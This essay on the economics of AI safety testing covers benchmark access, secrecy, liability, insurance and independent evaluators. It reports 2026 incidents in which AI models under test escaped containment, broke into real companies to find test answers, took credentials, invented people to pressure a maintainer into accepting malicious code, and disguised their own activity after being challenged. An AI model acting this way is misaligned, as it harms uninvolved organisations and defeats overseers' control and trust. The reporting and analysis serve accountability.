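A test's owner can give some people access and exclude others, and the results can mislead if one of the competitors has access. The two best-known cases involve arrangements that a safety test could easily have, though neither concerns a safety test.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, kept private to prevent contamination. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with around 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing this sooner, and some of the mathematicians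 who wrote the problems hadn't known.

OpenAI had agreed, only orally, not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by learning which branches of mathematics matter and what form the answers take, and by checking its progress whenever it likes. Epoch AI responded by preparing 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This is a better safeguard than a promise because it would let Epoch AI compare a model's performance on the two sets.

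Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type in whatever they want, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there are no fixed questions to leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

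A developer that can submit many versions and publish only the best score has an advantage even if nobody cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that it submits 27 versions of equal quality and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. The developer can publish only that score and gain about 20 points on a competitor that submitted an equally good model once.

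Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received about 20 per cent of the data from the Arena's votes and Google about 19 per cent, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30 per cent. Visitors' questions show what voters tend to ask, so a developer can use them to tune its next model for the leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study, and argued that a developer isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models. That argument is weaker if smaller developers didn't know they could submit more.

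Developers also control access by deciding who can examine their systems. OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off particular safeguards during testing so the institute could examine the rest one at a time. OpenAI chooses who gets this access, and ordinary customers do not have it.

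### Keeping secrets from attackers and from competitors

Developers have at least two different reasons for secrecy. They may withhold a list of working jailbreaks to protect the public, or a poor test score mainly to protect sales. Besides the fear of helping attackers, Delaney and colleagues suggest that some safety research goes unpublished because it would help competitors make their models more capable. Another possibility they mention is that nobody made the effort to write the paper.

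The same document can contain both kinds of secret. Suppose one developer's agent obeys instructions in image captions 12 per cent of the time in the suite's tests. Publishing the exact captions would help criminals. Publishing the 12 per cent figure would give them little help, since they could try a few captions themselves, but it would be very useful to a company choosing an agent. Security is therefore a good reason for the developer to withhold the captions but a poor reason to withhold the figure.

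Once the developer has repaired its agent, hiding the captions no longer protects its own customers, though it may still protect customers of other developers whose agents have the same weakness. A developer worried about attackers would probably warn those other developers privately, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do with jailbreaks. If it tells nobody, it is more likely to be protecting its reputation or a commercial advantage.

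The law doesn't always separate these motives. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

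Having to explain a redaction is useful because it at least makes the developer choose a reason. A reader who sees that a failure rate is missing "to protect trade secrets" can draw her own conclusions. But she can't check whether the reason is true, and nobody has to approve the redaction beforehand. Trade secrets are also a broad category, since a finding that would deter customers has commercial value because customers don't know about it.

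### Permission to test

Trade-secret law lets a developer keep its own safety findings secret, but it doesn't prohibit an outsider from discovering the same faults by using the product. Terms of use can close that gap by forbidding the kind of use that would reveal them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws in their models. The terms are meant to deter misuse, and a researcher who asks a model for help with fraud to see whether it refuses looks much like someone attempting fraud. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Most leading models are available only through an account, which the researcher may also need for all her other work.

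Suspensions also affect people who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who studied milder attacks than the ones they thought most important, or who waited to see what happened to others. Some showed their findings only to close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish, so findings that could have been public goods became club goods shared by a few people. These accounts come from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, who had an interest in easier access, so they don't show how common these experiences were.

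Some companies run programmes that give selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute. People with contacts at OpenAI seemed more likely to get into its programmes, while others might never receive a reply. A company that selects its own critics can also favour those who share its outlook. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a backlog of applications may explain some of these problems.

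They proposed that companies commit to two protections:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company would promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith, provided the researcher follows its published rules for reporting flaws.
- *A technical safe harbour.* The company would not suspend or restrict the researcher's account for doing this research.

Criminals could pose as researchers. A legal promise is fairly safe from this abuse because it depends on how the person behaved, so someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not qualify. Technical protection is harder to restrict to real researchers, since a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Under the first option,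 the developer no longer chooses who qualifies, but a talented amateur with no institution to vouch for her gets little help.

Several hundred people supported the proposal in an open letter, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exception for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The exception would have let researchers bypass technical locks on protected works, which US copyright law otherwise forbids. The Office accepted that researchers had real worries, but thought these came largely from companies' terms and account suspensions, which the exception would not change. That seems correct, and it leaves companies to decide whether to change those practices.

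*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, calls for standard forms for reporting flaws, company reporting programmes that include a safe harbour, and a shared system to pass reports to every developer affected. That system would be most useful for weaknesses that agents have in common, such as obeying hidden instructions.

### Paying for data without hiding it

American pesticide law offers a way to pay for safety data without keeping it from everyone else. A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to give the Environmental Protection Agency studies of its effects on health and the environment. These studies are expensive, and the public would gain nothing if a second company selling the same chemical repeated the animal tests. But if the second company could use the first one's studies for free, each company would prefer to wait for the other to do them.

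The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act protects test data in two stages. For a new active ingredient, the company that submitted the original data normally has ten years in which nobody else may rely on them without its permission. Outside that protection, a later applicant may rely on a study without permission if it offers to pay compensation. If the two companies can't agree on an amount within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration. The duty to pay ends 15 years after the data were submitted, and anyone can then rely on them for free.

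The law also lets the public see the safety studies, with some exceptions, but a competitor would have to pay to base an application on them. A toxicologist can therefore check the studies for mistakes while the owner keeps the right to payment. Most of the other arrangements described here protect the owner's income by hiding the information.

The Supreme Court considered the limits of such a scheme in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) and held that safety data could be a company's property if state law protected them as trade secrets. A government that had promised to keep the data confidential and then let others use them might owe the company compensation. But a company that submitted data after the rules had changed knew the terms and had no such claim. A government that wants AI developers to share tests would therefore do better to set the terms before developers build the tests.

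Suppose one of the invented developers built the hidden-instruction suite for $5 million and the other five could use it by paying an equal share of the cost. Each of the six would pay about $830,000. The suite is worth $1 million to a small developer, so each small developer would gain about $170,000 and none would be shut out. Together, the six would gain the full $7 million. A large developer could afford to build the suite if it expected only one other to join, because half of the cost is $2.5 million and the suite is worth $4 million to it. A small developer could do so only if it was sure that all the others would join.

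The pesticide law doesn't say how to calculate compensation, so companies and arbitrators argue about whether to divide the cost equally, by sales or in some other way. The law's time periods would also need to be much shorter for AI, because a suite of planted texts would be largely obsolete after ten years of exclusive use.

A bigger difference is that a pesticide company can't sell its product without the data, so it has to pay, get permission or repeat the studies. An AI developer can usually release its agent without paying for the suite. Compensation is a way to share the cost of a test among companies that need it, so something else has to make AI developers need the test.

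## When failures fall on people outside the firm

Liability for accidents is one way to give AI developers a reason to test. A developer that has to pay when its agent harms a stranger will pay something for a test that prevents the harm. Without liability, a developer can keep the gains from a test, through better products, secrecy or access fees, while outsiders bear part of the loss from any fault the test misses. These outsiders didn't choose the agent and had no say in how much testing was enough.

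### Four ways outsiders lose

The simplest case is direct harm to someone with no connection to the developer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package on a real public registry during what was meant to be a closed exercise. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware and had no part in the exercise. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

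Several developers' models can also share a fault. In tests during 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini both hacked real companies while working on tasks about fictional ones. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's Heather Adkins said that Gemini mistook the real websites for part of its test, and Anthropic gives much the same explanation for Claude. The two cases are imperfect evidence of a shared fault, because the same outside evaluator ran both tests and had left both models with internet access by mistake. But if a developer finds a shared fault and repairs only its own model, people outside the firm are still exposed to that fault in other developers' models.

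A failure at one developer can damage the reputation of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown after breaches at four companies. A slowdown would also restrict developers that had no breaches. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a collective action problem in which an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt the whole industry, so each firm's care also protects its competitors.

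Developers seem to expect the public to judge them together. Anthropic's account of its breaches ends with a list of ways those breaches differed from OpenAI's. But the evidence for this kind of loss is weaker than the evidence for direct harm, since nobody has measured how many sales one developer lost because of another's breach. Some of the loss of trust may also be deserved, in which case it helps customers.

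Finally, people outside the firm lose more if they hear about a failure late. The best-documented case involves a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November 2026.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 am, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

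The agency learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. In that time, someone with worse intentions could presumably have found the same weakness. OpenAI said it had spent the time before notifying the agency "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because false alarms waste people's time. OpenAI was also reviewing billions of runs, while Anthropic reviewed 141,006. Even so, Anthropic took only three days after identifying all its incidents to contact the organisations its models had breached, including one that was harder to reach than a national government.

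The damage in Australia appears to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the non-public material included aggregate statistics and file names. The government also bears some of the blame. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems failed to notice the intrusion, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine this failure.

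Prompt disclosure can help people well beyond the victim. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had breached another company. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and by the following day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Google's incidents dated from May but became public only in September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Google said it hadn't needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be true of Gemini, which Google says stopped each time. But a public warning about the test environment could have helped other developers that used it, if anyone knew of the problem before late July. That is when the evaluator says it told all the affected developers.

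### When the test does the damage

All these breaches happened during tests or other internal work, before any customer was involved. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Testing can therefore harm people outside the firm as well as benefit them.

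The largest of the breaches began during a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well several models could hack with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They also used four accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

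OpenAI paid for the test, but Hugging Face's staff had to detect the intrusion, stop it and begin investigating. OpenAI then helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. A few outsiders also benefited, because the models had found unknown flaws in other companies' software, which OpenAI reported to those companies.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the earlier warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says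 the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI disclosed these signs itself. One internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July hadn't understood how serious this was.

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran the tests that led to another group of breaches, in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real companies. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had found its own way out. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds that Irregular was involved in an OpenAI incident separate from the Hugging Face breach.

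Anthropic reported three victims, Google three and Meta one. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Google said its model caused no harm. B360's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta had hired Irregular, so Meta paid for a test that led to a breach at an unrelated company.

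The AI firms disclosed their incidents in different ways. Anthropic published its account within a week of finding the incidents. Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Adkins says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google told the three affected companies, but Google did not tell the public.

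Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that either company could have caught it by checking the internet connection or reading the logs. When two companies run a test together, each may assume that the other has done the checking. Developers can save money by sharing an evaluator's well-built test environment, but any flaw in it also affects all of their tests.

A public body caused the third set of problems. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* describes as taxpayer-funded, was testing seven models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of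 a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no real-world harm, though the maintainer still had to deal with the agent, and a member of the public examined the suspicious code in a secure environment. AISI notified GitHub, where most of this happened, and other people affected, and published a technical report.

Unlike Irregular, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do without them. It now says it failed to reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI makes no profit from testing, so the profit motive can't explain the lapse. But neither a public institute's budget nor a company's accounts include harm to strangers, and staff who want a realistic test may give that harm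 too little weight.

These cases complicate the argument that society gets too little testing. Economists who study accidents distinguish between how much people do something and how carefully they do it, such as how many miles they drive and how carefully they drive them. The breaches suggest that testers take too little care, but they don't show that testers run too many tests, since the same tests revealed behaviour that somebody needed to know about.

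Being more careful takes money and time. OpenAI said its stricter controls after the breach would slow its research. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. An AI company suggested its model could instead find new flaws on the open internet. This would be cheaper for the company, but the owners of the systems the model probed would bear the risk.

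The builder of the hypothetical hidden-instruction suite faces a similar choice. Suppose it costs $300,000 to check that the suite's mock environment is cut off from the internet, and skipping the check adds a 1 per cent chance of $100 million in harm to outsiders. The check prevents $1 million of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But if the builder expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, its share of that expected harm is $100,000, and it saves $200,000 on average by skipping the check.

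### How liability changes the price of a test

The same reasoning applies to developers deciding whether to buy the suite. Suppose each developer without it has an additional 2 per cent chance per year of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, such as people whose websites its agent tampers with. The expected harm from each of these developers is $2 million a year. Suppose also that the suite removes this risk completely, which no real test would, and stays useful for one year. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

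The suite is worth $1 million to a small developer, which would refuse to buy it at $1.5 million because it would lose $500,000. Yet the purchase would also be worth $2 million to outsiders, for a total of $3 million. The outsiders would gain by contributing the missing $500,000, but they are scattered strangers who don't know which of them the agent would harm, and each would rather let the others pay.

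Liability makes the developer take outsiders' losses into account. If it had to pay for all the harm, the suite would save it $2 million in expected damages on top of the original $1 million, so it would accept any price below $3 million. The suite would be worth $6 million to a large developer, up from $4 million. The table gives the most the owner could earn by selling to the two large developers or to all six.

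| Share of the harm that developers pay for | Worth to a large developer | Worth to a small developer | Revenue from selling to two | Revenue from selling to all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $1 million | $8 million | $6 million |
| 10% | $4.2 million | $1.2 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million |
| 25% | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| All | $6 million | $3 million | $12 million | $18 million |

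With full liability, the owner earns most by charging $3 million, and all six developers buy. With 10 per cent liability, the owner earns more by selling only to the two large developers, as it does with no liability, but its price rises from $4 million to $4.2 million. The four small developers don't buy in either case, so outsiders face the same $8 million of expected harm a year.

The owner switches to the lower price once developers pay for more than a quarter of the harm. The change is sudden because there are only two sizes of developer. In a market with many sizes, more developers would probably buy as liability rose, so even a little liability would do some good.

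Full liability is hard on small developers. Each pays $3 million for a suite that saves it $3 million, so the suite's owner gets all the benefit, and the developer ends up $2 million a year worse off than it was with neither the suite nor liability. A developer that earned less than that from its agents would withdraw them. This would be good if the agents did more harm than good, but a product can be worth much more to its customers than its developer earns from it.

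### Harm nobody traces and firms that can't pay

Developers who are fully liable under the law may still pay for only a tenth of the harm they cause. One reason is that victims often don't know who harmed them, or even that anyone did.

In the breaches of 2026, neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face had detected its attackers, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. In AISI's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public.

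Victims often find out only if the developer searches its own records and tells them. Liability can make this less likely, because a developer that has to pay for every breach it reports has a reason not to look. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. But reporting late can also hurt a developer. OpenAI's delay angered the Prime Minister, and the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

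The other reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it lacks the money to compensate its victims in full. Suppose a small developer has $10 million and its agent causes $100 million of harm. The developer goes bankrupt, and its victims receive a tenth of what they lost. The developer's expected damages are 2 per cent of $10 million, or $200,000, so the suite is worth only $1.2 million to it.

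Insolvency is worse here than a general 10 per cent liability because it affects only the small developers. The two large developers can pay damages in full, so the suite is still worth $6 million to each of them. The owner can earn $12 million by selling only to those two, or $7.2 million by selling to every developer, so it has even less reason to lower its price.

Even large developers can be judgment-proof if the catastrophe is big enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling, as strong evidence that limited assets weaken firms' incentives to be careful. It also describes a small effect in the other direction. If an accident bankrupts a firm, its victims can't claim the money it has already spent on safety, so precautions cost the firm slightly less than they appear to. With a 2 per cent chance of such an accident,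 $1 million of testing effectively costs the firm about $20,000 less.

### When insurers would pay for safety research

Compulsory insurance is one remedy for insolvency. If the law required every developer to hold $100 million of cover, an insurer would have to charge an untested small developer at least $2 million a year. A developer that bought the suite could avoid that premium, so the suite would again be worth $3 million to it. Cover has to be compulsory because a firm that can escape its debts through bankruptcy has little reason to insure against them.

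This only works if the insurer knows which developers have used the suite and charges them less. If it charges everyone the same premium, the suite's value to a large developer falls from $6 million back to $4 million, because the insurer now covers the developer's liability and testing doesn't lower its premium. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will cover the loss.

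*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain from wider use of AI insurance, though he says it didn't finance the research. Trout finds that insurers can add little where accidents hurt customers, because customers already put pressure on firms. He thinks insurers could help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, which is a more extreme version of what happened at OpenAI seven months later.

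Insurers can encourage care by inspecting their customers, refusing to cover careless ones or leaving them to pay part of each loss. They can also pay for research, as car insurers have done by funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout argues that three insurers with 80 per cent of the market could organise this more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers.

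That advantage is smaller for frontier AI, where the leading developers are already few enough to organise themselves. An AI insurer would add a financial interest in preventing harm to outsiders. Whether that interest is strong enough for the insurer to fund research depends on how much of the market it covers.

Suppose a single insurer covers all six invented developers. If they all use the suite, the insurer's expected claims fall by $12 million, so it could pay the $5 million cost and give the suite to its customers free. An insurer that covered only two developers would save $4 million and would not pay. If two insurers covered three developers each, each insurer would save $6 million and could afford the suite, but each might wait for the other to buy it. Competition could also force an insurer to pass its savings on through lower premiums, leaving it too little to recover the cost.

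For frontier AI, Trout favours one specialised insurer that covers the few major developers against catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He thinks this is unlikely unless the law requires developers to insure. He argues that the requirement should apply only to catastrophic risks and should rule out pure captives. A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures, so the same owner would bear the loss with or without the policy.

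Insurance can help with insolvency, but insurers would still have little reason to fund research into harm that nobody traces, because such harm produces no claims. Insurance could also make hidden harm more common. Critics have found cases in which insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information or treating compliance as a formality. Trout thinks that no-fault liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, would limit such tactics. He also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, and underpricing weakens customers' incentive to test.

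A fault shared by several models is a problem for an insurer. If the six invented developers' risks were independent, two or more would cause harm in the same year only about once in 175 years. If all six agents shared a weakness that a single attack could exploit, the insurer would face $600 million of claims at once, one year in 50. The expected cost is $12 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs far more money in reserve, and it has only six customers to spread the loss over. The insurer would have a strong reason to fund the search for such a weakness, but it might prefer not to offer the cover.

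## Third-party evaluators and who pays them

An insurer that charges less for a well-tested agent has to decide which test results to believe, and so do customers and governments. Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests. An outside tester may be more credible, but the developer usually chooses it, decides what it can see and sometimes pays it. Readers who suspect the tester wants to please the developer may ignore even an accurate finding.

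### Why buyers may not believe a true finding

The safety of an AI agent is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge it even after using the agent. A company may use an agent for a year without learning that the agent has followed a hidden instruction.

An invented example shows how much depends on trust. A company considering an agent to book its travel would gain $100,000 from a safe one and lose $200,000 from an unsafe one. Half the agents on sale are safe, so without more information the company would lose $50,000 on average by buying one, and it doesn't buy. Suppose an outside tester has now passed the agent. Every tester passes all the safe agents, but a strict one also passes 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, and a lenient one 80 per cent.

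| What the customer believes about the tester | Chance that the agent is safe | Average gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 91% | $73,000 |
| It is equally likely to be strict or lenient | 69% | $7,000 |
| It is lenient | 56% | −$33,000 |

A pass from a strict tester is worth $73,000 to a customer that knows the tester is strict, but only $7,000 to one that can't tell, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

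The problem gets worse if developers choose their testers. Developers with unsafe agents will all go to lenient testers, so a customer that can't tell the testers apart should assume that any pass came from a lenient one, and won't buy. Developers with safe agents then lose sales too. They would pay for a tester that everyone knew to be strict, which is a good argument for leaving testing to the market. A tester with a reputation for strictness can charge for it, and has something to lose by being lenient. But it loses that reputation only if people discover its mistakes, which may take years because testing is a credence good.

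Letting developers choose their testers can mislead customers even if every tester is strict. Suppose half of all agents are safe, and each tester passes every safe agent and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If a developer uses only one tester and the agent passes, a customer can be 91 per cent confident that it is safe. Now suppose the developer can hire three testers in turn and publish only a pass. If the testers' mistakes are independent, an unsafe agent has a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one pass, so the customer's confidence in a published pass should fall to 79 per cent.

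Something similar happened in finance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) recounts that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages. The agencies may also have honestly misjudged the housing market, but the arrangement gave them little reason to be careful.

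### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A tester's independence depends partly on who pays it, but also on who chooses it and who can withhold its findings.

| Source of money | Example | Who picks the tester | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | No settled rules yet |
| Donors | METR at Anthropic | The developer, if METR agrees | The developer, through redactions |
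| Investors | Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks | The start-up or its customers | Depends on the contract |
| A levy on developers | Proposals only | The fund's administrator | Depends on the fund's rules |

Developers can pay for as much testing as they want, but they can also stop paying. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that a tester with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

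METR, the nonprofit evaluator, depends on donations instead. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. According to CNBC, METR's latest tax filing shows contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay commitments over several years. Still, the increase is large. Less than a year earlier, METR was appealing for money, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

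Donations suit a tester that wants to publish its findings, because it doesn't have to sell them. But donors can free ride on one another and may lose interest. They can also have interests of their own. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

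METR has at least shown that it will criticise a company it works with. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's effect on research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, among other things. A tester that depended on Anthropic's fees might have published the same review, but readers would have had more reason to suspect that it had left something out.

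Investors are a newer source of money. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Its benchmarks measure how well models do industry-specific tasks, so only some of its work is likely to bear on safety. Investors expect a return, so somebody eventually has to pay for the tests. If developers pay, they have the same influence over the tester as before. If the buyers of AI systems pay, the tester has a good reason to be accurate, but it has to keep its findings from people who haven't paid. The findings are then a club good, unavailable to small companies that can't afford the subscription.

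### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access much like an employee's, whereas an ordinary outside tester sees mostly the finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

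Anthropic announced its first such partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and checking whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages $200 million a year per company, almost 15 times what METR received in 2024.

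Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators meaningfully independent. According to AFP, they wanted evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems not to meet the condition about other business. NPR reports that it already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and that neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

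A large consulting firm such as Accenture can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small evaluator can, but size didn't keep Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The audit fee may influence an auditor less than the other business it could lose by delivering an unwelcome audit.

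Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, differs in that METR planned to use its own money for embedded work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they hide.

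These terms apply to the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biology evaluator SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier offers more information and much the same publication rights as METR's. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared published findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

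### What redactions do to a finding

The first results of the METR arrangement came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

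Readers of this assessment know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than not knowing. But they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The report is therefore something of a credence good itself. Its value depends on whether readers trust METR, just as an agent's value depends on whether customers trust its developer.

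METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had less of this problem. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions. That report was about the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control, while the later one was about the pace of research, where the evidence is more useful to competitors, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive.

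Evaluators may face a more general trade-off. With deeper access, they see more of what a developer most wants to hide, so they can reach better-informed conclusions but publish a smaller part of their evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) more or less accepts this. It says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators should see this material and report their reasoned conclusions. This works for readers who have good reason to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters more as the developer redacts more.

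### The dismissals at OpenAI

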